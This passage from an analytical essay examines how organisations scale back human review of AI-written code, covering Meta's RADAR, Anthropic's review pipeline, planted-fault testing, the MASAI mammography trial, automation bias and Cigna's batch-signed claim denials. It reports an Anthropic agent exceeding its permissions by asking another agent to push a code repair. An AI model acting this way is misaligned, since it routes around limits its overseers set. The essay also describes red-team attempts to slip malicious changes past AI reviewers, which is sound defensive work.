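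The team must also make sure that no planted fault reaches the product. A coordinator who does not review these changes could keep a private list of the exact versions that contain planted faults. The merge gate would check this list only after the reviewer had decided, so that a failed check could not reveal the fault beforehand. It would block any version on the list, and block everything if it could not read the list. The system would then show the reviewer the fault, delete the faulty copy and ask for approval of the clean version. Agents should not have access to the gate's settings or to the faulty copy, since they might repeat its fault elsewhere. The fault should also be harmless to run, because careful reviewers may try the code on their own machines.

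The airport studies give some guidance on which faults to plant. The coordinator could reuse old faults that reached users, since these are realistic and at least one reviewer has already missed them. Faults that everyone catches should be dropped, and the rest should be of many kinds, because reviewers may otherwise learn to look only for the planted ones. Planting would also make faults more common, so reviewers may catch a larger share of faults during the test than they did before it. If 5% of changes are already faulty, planting faults in a random 10% of all changes raises the share of faulty changes to about 14.5%.

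Reviewers should know in advance that some changes will contain planted faults, though not which ones. In 2021, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system barred the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes without the maintainers' consent.

### Software that decides how many radiologists look

Planted items keep people alert, but people still have to examine every item. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software could direct radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software rated each scan's risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists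 find suspicious areas. Every scan still had a human reader, unlike the changes that CodeRabbit releases without review.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers each method missed. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

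| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the software, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count any rate up to 20% higher as no worse than the usual method, so the software narrowly passed. The trial does not establish that the software prevents interval cancers, but the higher catch rate is statistically significant.

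The rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the software group, but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without the software. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks most of the benefit is real, because the extra cancers were mainly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

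MASAI is strong evidence for risk tiering because it followed patients and compared randomly chosen groups. But the screening software both sorted the scans by risk and pointed out suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the two effects. A software team that only sorts its changes by risk should not expect the same result, especially if nobody has tested how well its sorting predicts faults.

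### When the software is wrong

Software meant to help people check scans can also mislead them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

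Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the software misled them. The same review describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

A newer and smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), found a clearer difference by experience. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. The AI's errors were false alarms,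 so the study does not show whether experience also protects readers when software misses something.

These experiments are compatible with MASAI. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of scans, and a moderately experienced reader follows it as often as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The reader would rate about 77% of all scans correctly, hardly worse than the 80% with perfect advice. A good average can hide very poor performance on the few scans the software gets wrong, where the human reader matters most. In MASAI, when the software rated a cancer low-risk, only one radiologist, aided by the software, could catch it. The trial indicates that such misses did not outweigh the benefits overall, but a programme with worse software could get a different result.

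A code reviewer who reads an AI reviewer's verdict first faces the same risk. The team could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, at least for risky changes. When it plants faults, it could also include some that its AI reviewer misses, to find out whether people still catch them.

### Counting what reviewers missed

MASAI could measure harm because missed cancers are usually found later. The tumour grows, the woman sees a doctor, and the diagnosis is recorded with a date and a type. The researchers could count these interval cancers in both groups over the same period. They also needed many women, because interval cancers are rare, with only about 175 in both groups together.

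A missed software fault may stay hidden for years if nobody uses that part of the program, or disappear when someone rewrites the code for another reason. If it causes a failure, engineers usually repair it quickly and may not record which change introduced it. A failure may also result from a combination of changes that were each harmless alone, in which case no single review was at fault.

Even with good records, most teams are too small for such a comparison. At 5% prevalence and a 60% catch rate, 20 of every 1,000 changes the invented team merges would contain a serious fault that review missed. If one in ten of these faults caused a failure that someone traced back to the change, the rate would be 2 per 1,000, close to the rate of interval cancers. The team merges about 3,250 changes a year, so it would trace six or seven such faults a year. It would need 27 years to trace as many faults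 as there were interval cancers in MASAI.

A company could randomly assign its low-risk changes to either one or two reviewers, and have engineers who do not know how many reviewers each change had trace every serious failure to the change that caused it. If the company merges 100,000 changes a year, it would have about 200 traced faults after the first year.

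## How Meta and Anthropic decide which changes a person reads

Meta merges many code changes before a person has reviewed them, including some that nobody will ever review. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), estimates each change's risk and sends only some changes to human reviewers. The software in the Swedish mammogram trial sorted scans in a similar way, but a radiologist still read every scan.

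Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* why the company built RADAR. Over a year, the average change merged by a person became 105.9% longer, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes. If the growth in length applies to all changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). The share of reviews completed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

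### Which changes can skip review

RADAR treats changes differently depending on where they come from. The simplest are bulk edits that follow a fixed rule, such as replacing an old function with a new one throughout the codebase. Once someone approves the rule, the resulting changes need neither a risk score nor an AI review. Bulk edits written by an AI model can vary from file to file, so RADAR checks each one.

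Many other changes come from RACER, a Meta agent that does routine jobs such as deleting unused code. It follows runbooks, each containing prewritten instructions for one type of change. At the time of the study, RACER merged about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without revisions by people. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident (a failure in a live service). It also needs low rates of reversion and rejection, and enough merged changes to make those rates meaningful. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta excludes runbooks with "test" in their names so agents do not alter the testing system without supervision.

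Changes written by people can also qualify if the author has a suitable job and belongs to a team that responds to failures. Whatever the source, RADAR's AI-reviewed routes exclude open-source code, code subject to US financial reporting law, and code that needs additional reviews. The table shows the usual rules.

| Source of the change | Risk score must be among | AI review of each change | Human review if it passes |
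|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk edit by a fixed rule | No requirement | No | None |
| Bulk edit by an AI model | The safest 20% | Yes | None, but a person can object before the merge |
| RACER runbook with a strong record | The safest 50% | Yes | None, but a person can object before the merge |
| Other RACER runbook | The safest 20% | Yes | None, but a person can object before the merge |
| Person | The safest 5% | Yes | After the merge, or none if the change passes stricter checks |

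People probably face the strictest threshold because a runbook repeats one narrow task, so Meta can count how often it goes wrong, while a person's next change could be almost anything. Adams and colleagues say only that human and automated changes differ in risk and volume.

### The risk score and the AI reviewer

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta first used the score to decide which low-risk changes could still go ahead during code freezes, when a company stops most changes. About 20 of Meta's tools now use the score. The score ranks changes against one another, so a threshold of 20 admits the safest 20%.

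An AI reviewer then reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Deleting unused code, changing the formatting and adding tests count as safe. Logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risky, and a single risk sign sends the change to a person. The AI reviewer must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is right when it gives an 8, so we can't tell from the score how many faults it misses.

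A change that also passes the automated tests can merge. AI-written changes first wait for a set period, during which a person can reject them. A human author can merge immediately and have a colleague review the change later, or wait for an ordinary review. Reviewing later avoids the delay, but the colleague may read less closely when the code is already running and nobody is waiting for an answer. Meta has not published how many faults these later reviews find.

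Each organisation within Meta can choose its own risk-score thresholds. One has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score hardly restricts them, and relies on the AI reviewer instead. For those changes, RADAR has one fewer working safeguard than its design suggests.

### Choosing a threshold

Meta relaxed one of its thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. A looser threshold saves reviewers' time but lets through some faults that they would have caught:

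extra faults = faulty changes no longer read × share that reviewers would have caught

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, each taking 15 minutes to review. Without review, 50 of them would cause an incident, and careful reviewers catch 60% of those. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which it flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the dangerous ones. Suppose this company's score does equally well, and that the riskiest half of its changes includes 90% of the dangerous ones.

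| What people read | Review hours a month | Extra incidents, compared with reading everything | Hours saved per extra incident, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,500 | 0 | – |
| The riskiest half | 1,250 | 3 | 417 |
| The riskiest 10% | 250 | 12 | 111 |
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 14 |

If an incident takes 150 hours of engineers' work, the company should stop reading the safer half of changes, because this saves 417 hours for each extra incident. It should not cut back further to the riskiest 10%, because that saves only 111 hours for each additional incident. A manager who compared reading 10% directly with reading everything could easily miss this, because the two steps together save 2,250 hours for 12 extra incidents, or 188 hours each. That average is above 150 only because the first step saves so many hours per incident.

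The calculation changes if reviewers are overloaded. Suppose they try to read everything but catch only 20% of the 50 dangerous changes, so 40 get through. If they instead read only the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores and catch 60% of the dangerous ones there, 32 get through (20 unread and 12 missed). The company has fewer incidents with a tenth of the reading. This holds even with a much worse risk score, as long as the top 10% contains more than a third of the dangerous changes.

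Some harms, such as a leak of users' private messages, are hard to express in engineers' hours. A company can deal with these by requiring human review of certain code, whatever its score, as Meta does for code that affects its financial reports.

### RADAR's results

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. It approved about 60% of eligible changes after Meta relaxed the threshold. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so the effect of the new threshold is unclear. They also don't report what share of all Meta's changes RADAR handles.

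The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% shorter with RADAR than with human review. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, in which case the reduction would be about 77%.

Engineers reverted changes reviewed by RADAR a third as often as all other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR picks the changes that look safest, so they should cause fewer incidents however good or bad its review is. In the example above, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of the dangerous ones, so without any review they would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the other 90%. The low incident rate is therefore good evidence that Meta can recognise safe changes,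 but weak evidence that its AI reviewer reviews those changes as well as a person would.

The rates may also look better than they should because Adams and colleagues calculate them "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include about 200,000 changes that RADAR did not merge. A change that never merges can't be reverted or cause an incident. If none of those 200,000 merged by another route, the rates among merged changes would be about 1.6 times as high. They would still be much lower than the rates for other changes, at roughly half the reversion rate and a thirty-first of the incident rate.

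According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means they thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, it is the most direct evidence that skipping human review did little harm, but Adams and colleagues don't say who the experts were or how they decided.

All the researchers worked at Meta, which has not released the underlying data. They acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that other things changed during the rollout. Meta could settle much of the doubt by having people review a random sample of the changes that pass every check. The faults those reviewers found would show what RADAR misses. With hundreds of thousands of changes to draw from, the sample could be large without taking up much of the time saved.

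### Growth at Anthropic

Anthropic's output has grown even faster. Anthropic (2026) reports merging about 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day "as of September". The second figure seems to be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May average. Reviewing that many changes at 15 minutes each would take 4,250 hours a day, or more than 700 people reviewing for six hours each.

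Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the company's merged code. More than half of the code reaches the shared codebase through an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that staff can direct from Slack.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) is the most detailed account of how Anthropic reviews code, but it covers only the Claude Code team, which keeps its code separate from the codebase with 17,000 daily merges. Wang wrote it with Morgan Westlee Lunt and Osmani, whose essay on agentic review was cautious about letting changes through unread. They argue that whether a person read the code is a poor guide to safety, and that a team should instead ask what could go wrong with a change and whether a person or an automated check is more likely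 to catch it.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without an increase in reversions or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for them. Wang counts time spent repairing bad code as part of review time, so that the team can't claim to have saved time that engineers later spend on repairs.

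Anthropic's policy has changed recently. In March 2026, Anthropic told customers in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests. By July, Claude was the only reviewer of some parts of Claude Code, according to two members of the team who spoke to Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). By October, an automated classifier was deciding whether a change needed approval from two people, one or none.

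### What Anthropic's engineers still approve

Some parts of Claude Code have owners who must approve every change. One is the system prompt, the instructions that shape how the agent behaves. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, also lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control automated testing. A fault in any of these could spread widely or disable other safeguards. For instance, a faulty updater might be unable to install its own fix.

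Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, also wants experts to review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system (*Running an AI-native engineering org*, 2026). Fung involves lawyers in decisions about legal risk, and designers and product managers in matters of taste. Clinton reports that entire codebases elsewhere at Anthropic have strict rules for human approval.

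For other changes, Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* advises customers to have automated reviewers look for faults while people decide whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose an agent adds a button that deletes a user's account. An AI reviewer can check that the button works and that nobody can delete someone else's account. A person still has to decide whether deletion should be immediate or users should have a month to change their minds.

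Judging intent takes less time than reading every line, but a change can carry out the plan and also do something outside it. The reviewer depends on a summary or other checks to catch the addition. At Anthropic, engineers sometimes have Claude explain a complicated change for reviewers. A persuasive explanation could mislead them, and Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier for the same reason. Reviewers can guard against this by asking what the change does beyond the plan and by trying the result.

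People also have to tell the AI reviewer when to stop. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says that having Claude search for flaws is very effective but can be "myopic", and that engineers had to stop it from overcomplicating the new system to deal with hypothetical problems. One Claude Code pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo.

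The team gradually withdrew human reviewers over more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and the team stopped requiring human review for certain files once Claude was catching 100% of the issues in them. This approach is sensible, but a perfect score can overstate how reliable Claude is. If Claude caught all of 20 known issues, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%. The score also leaves out any fault that both Claude and the human reviewers missed.

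### Automated review, testing and rollback

A change to Claude Code passes through several automated checks before and after a person might see it. First, Claude runs the tests on its own work, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's reasoning, so Claude has usually reviewed and corrected a change before anyone opens a pull request.

Once the pull request is open, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. The system posts only the findings that pass the vote. Voting reduces false alarms, which should help people take the remaining comments seriously, but it cannot catch a bug that none of the searching agents reported. A separate security review follows. Failed tests or unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

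After any human approval, a merge queue retests the change against the latest code. This catches changes that work separately but fail together, a problem that becomes more likely when thousands merge each day. New features then go out behind flags, which are switches that turn a feature on or off without another code change. Anthropic's employees try each feature first, and the company releases it to customers in stages. If something breaks, engineers can turn off the flag, repair the code or undo the change.

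Quick rollback lets a team accept more faults, because each one does less damage. If 20 faults a month each disrupted 100,000 users for an hour, cutting each interruption to 30 minutes would prevent as much disruption as halving the number of faults. But rollback can't recover a stolen password and may not restore a customer's deleted files, so faults that could cause such lasting damage need to be caught before release.

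Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reversions would still have risen by 20%. The falling share is encouraging, but it may partly reflect an increase in small, easy changes. It also excludes bad changes that engineers handle by turning off the change's flag or writing a correction.

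Anthropic has also tested its AI reviewers on faults that caused past incidents. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. That would prevent a good deal of harm, since all of these bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, but about two-thirds would still have been missed. The Claude Code team adds changes that caused incidents to a test set, and checks that new versions of the AI reviewer do not get worse at catching them. Scores on that set will rise as engineers adjust the reviewer to old mistakes, so they may overstate how well it handles new ones.

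Clinton's security team therefore also tries to slip malicious changes past the AI reviewers. New AI reviewers start in a trial mode in which people must approve their comments. People later recheck a sample of the changes AI approved, weighted toward risky ones. These checks are among the best safeguards in the process because they can reveal faults nobody has reported. Anthropic has not published how many planted changes its reviewers caught or how many bad approvals the rechecks found. Because it also sells its AI reviewer, results that outsiders could check would be especially useful.

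At Anthropic, an agent that investigated failures had permission to read records and write messages, but not to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a repair, which Anthropic's designers had not expected. A human approver caught this at the review stage and stopped it. Clinton concluded that a company must limit which other agents an agent can reach, as well as what it can do itself.

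### The dispute over reading code

Some developers want to go further than Anthropic. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) says he no longer reads code and tells other developers to stop too, because reading it slows their agents down. He sets the task and its limits, agents collect evidence that the result works, and he asks another model about anything unusual. He makes an exception for truly critical code, such as code where a mistake could endanger lives.

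The strictest level of the SLSA framework requires nearly the opposite. Two people must be involved in a change before it merges, however many AI reviewers have checked it. The rule addresses a risk that has little to do with coding errors, which is that an attacker takes over one engineer's account or corrupts an agent. A second person can still refuse the change, while several copies of the same AI model might all fall for the same trick.

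Willison's view lies between these. In August 2026 he wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate software (*20 posts tagged “code-review”*). But in March he had warned developers not to send colleagues code they had not reviewed themselves. The two positions are compatible if the code's author is responsible for giving colleagues evidence that it works, whether from reading it, testing it or both.

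Clinton defends automated review partly on the grounds that human reviewers often miss security bugs. The comparison is fair, since careful reviewers in the studies of ordinary code review missed a large share of defects. He also cites Intercom, which makes customer service software and approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. The fall is impressive given the extra deployments, but other improvements may have contributed, and most of Intercom's pull requests were still not approved automatically.

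In practice, then, Bronsdon, Anthropic and Meta disagree mostly about which code is critical. Bronsdon would reserve human reading for a small number of dangerous systems. Anthropic adds billing, updates and security boundaries, and Meta excludes financial and open-source code, among other things. A company that can't say in advance which of its code could do serious harm is not ready to use any of these rules to decide what people read.

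### Blind spots shared by author and reviewer

The main objection to Anthropic's process is that Claude writes most of the code and also does the automated reviewing. If Claude misunderstands how a payment service behaves when a connection fails, it may write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason. Osmani had warned of such shared weaknesses in his essay.

Extra reviews help much less in that case. Suppose one AI review misses 30% of faults. If five reviews missed faults independently, all five would miss only 0.24% (0.3⁵). But suppose the model never notices 20% of faults and misses one in eight of the rest at random. A single review would still miss 30%, but five would miss just over 20%. Adding a different model that caught half of the faults the first never notices would reduce the total missed to about 10%.

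paddo has some evidence that this happens. He had Claude review his changes, then asked models from other companies to review them too. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice. Another bug let one user read another's files. About one in four of the second models' findings were wrong, so he had Claude check each finding before acting on it.

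These figures exaggerate how often a second model would help a typical team. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code had also changed between the two reviews, so Claude may never have seen some of the bugs. Most importantly, paddo did not compare the second model's review with another review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

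His tests of how models write code address that last problem better. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, every model he tried failed. Different models therefore have partly different weaknesses, at least when writing code, but a second model won't always succeed where the first fails.

Clinton replies that Anthropic gives each reviewing agent a narrow job and its own information, and claims that the agents "do not share biases and blindspots". A narrow job probably helps an agent notice things that a general reviewer would overlook. It is much less clear that a narrow job fills gaps in the model's knowledge, since every agent uses the same model. Anthropic could test this by giving its reviewers code containing serious faults that Claude had written and failed to notice, and comparing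 their results with those of another company's model and experienced engineers. Until someone does this, a team with critical code has good reason to use at least two different models, which costs little compared with an engineer's time.

### Unfamiliar kinds of change

A risk score is based on past changes, so it may fail on a kind of change that has never caused trouble before. Suppose a company starts letting agents adjust how its services share memory. If nobody had made such changes before, the company would have no incidents showing that they are dangerous, and they might look as safe as any other short edit.

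Ranking changes against one another has another weakness. If agents' work became twice as dangerous overall and Meta kept updating its rankings, half of the changes would still qualify as the safest 50%. A company therefore also needs to track the number of incidents and tighten the threshold when incidents increase.

Meta's rules partly address this problem by requiring each runbook to build up a record before its changes can merge without review. But a runbook that has merged 300 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1%. With a limit of 2,000 changes a day, that rate would mean 20 incidents a day. To be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, Meta would need about 30,000 changes without an incident.

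Daily limits reduce the damage if the record is misleading. If a runbook starts producing a fault that takes three days to discover, engineers have at most 30 changes to inspect under a limit of 10 a day, but may have 6,000 under a limit of 2,000. It makes sense to raise the limit slowly, and to lower it whenever someone updates the instructions or the model behind the runbook, because the old record then comes from a somewhat different agent.

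The AI reviewer also gives some protection, since it examines what the code does instead of relying on its history. It might flag a dangerous memory change even if the risk score is low. Adams and colleagues don't report how either safeguard performs on unfamiliar changes, so the worry remains reasonable but untested. The simplest precaution is to have people read the first few hundred changes of any new type, which would also produce the record that the score lacks.

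### Understanding code that nobody reads

Wang says review has two purposes, finding faults and building a shared understanding of the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team acknowledges that nobody has a complete picture of the codebase.

This is less unusual than it sounds, since no single person fully understands most large programs, but someone usually understands each part. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, argues that developers used to gain this knowledge by slowly reading each other's code and asking questions. He thinks much of that effort was wasted, but some of it let people discover whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If an agent can change a colleague's code without a conversation, two teams may build on opposite assumptions for months.

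Fung's team used to look for the person who had written a piece of code, but now starts by asking Claude why the code exists or what it affects. She reports that new engineers become productive much faster than they did a year ago and release code within their first week. This is evidence that people can work on the system without years of experience, but not that they would notice if Claude's explanation were wrong or could manage a failure that Claude couldn't diagnose.

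Adams and colleagues also consider what Meta loses when people review fewer changes. They conclude that the trade-off is currently favourable because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They mention a network analysis in support but don't report its results. The conclusion is plausible for routine work, since reviewers learn little from reading repeated deletions of unused code. It would be harder to defend if Meta extended RADAR to changes in how its products behave.

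Judging intent also depends on this knowledge. An engineer who has not read the billing code for a year may approve a sensible-sounding plan without realising that it conflicts with the way refunds work. The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether review still maintained their understanding, so a company could measure any loss itself. It could compare how long engineers take to find the cause of failures in code that people reviewed and in similar code that only AI reviewed. It could also hold occasional exercises where engineers diagnose a planted failure without an agent's help. If the engineers got slower each year, the company would need to have people read more of the code, including some changes with low risk scores.

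## Insurance denials signed in batches, and laws requiring human oversight

Meta and Anthropic openly merge some changes that no second person has read. But many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed such refusals in bulk without opening patients' files.

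### A list, a mismatch and a signature

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its designers listed the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for with particular diagnoses. When a claim arrives, software checks whether its procedure and diagnosis codes are paired on the list. If they are, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

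According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. A full-time employee who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each.

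Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim used to cost more than paying it. Former executives put the cost of processing a denial at up to a few hundred dollars. The expense of a proper review had therefore protected patients with small claims, even if nobody intended it to. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and went on to add it. Until then, it had paid for the test without any review. Officials expected the change to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and a full review of each claim could easily have cost more than that.

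Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, but a doctor would need a blood test to find one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and overruled Cigna, which then paid.

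Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed them at that rate, a second reviewer would see only 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes. A small number of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that the original denials were sound.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna wrote in a published rebuttal that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the refused amount. Cigna also said that a medical director receives no more than 50 claims at a time for individual review, according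 to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

None of these figures contradicts ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software checked about five million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them promptly. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim finishes a batch of 50 in a minute. The rebuttal leaves out the most useful number, which is how many claims the doctors approved out of those sent to them. If they almost never approved one, their review made little difference to patients.

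Cigna compares PxDx to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, which also refuses claims without a suitable diagnosis code. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds. A company may let software reject a claim for a coding error, but many states allow only doctors to decide that treatment is "not medically necessary".

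PxDx is a rule-based system, not an AI agent. It compares codes with a fixed list and doesn't learn or plan, and Cigna (2025) denied in court that it is even an "algorithm". The approval step is still comparable to approving an agent's work, because software produces decisions faster than people can examine them, and each takes effect when signed by someone who may know nothing about the case. As with the approvals that agents submitted at Bashi, the record names a qualified person as the decision-maker and omits who or what actually decided.

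One advantage of a fixed list over an agent is that it treats the same pair of codes the same way every time. Doctors could therefore examine the list once instead of every denial, much as Meta approves a rule for bulk edits and then lets the edits through. That would catch mistakes in the list, but it would not help a patient whose reason for needing the test appears only in the medical record.

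### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients said Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd disagreed, writing that the policies' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide even if "a medical director pushes the button".

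He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of a California statute that allows only a licensed and competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even have overseen the algorithm.

The court had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients also lost the right to challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims.

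By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients' request to represent others in the same position. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

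### Article 22 and meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

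Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the automated result without any real influence on it. Adding a signature is not enough, because the guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Courts have taken a similar view. Uber dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, partly because two employees had to agree on each dismissal. In 2023 the appeal court reversed that finding because Uber had not shown that the two employees' involvement was more than symbolic.

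Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a loan. In that case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. How often refusal follows a low score seems to be a measurable test of that reliance, but, like an approval rate, it does not show how carefully anyone at the bank reads the file.

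Article 22 gives companies a reason to be honest about automation. If an insurer admits that software made a decision and relies on one of the article's exceptions, the customer can ask for a person to look at it. The customer may never learn of this right if the insurer presents a rubber-stamped decision as a human one.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in fields that the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output when they see fit, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

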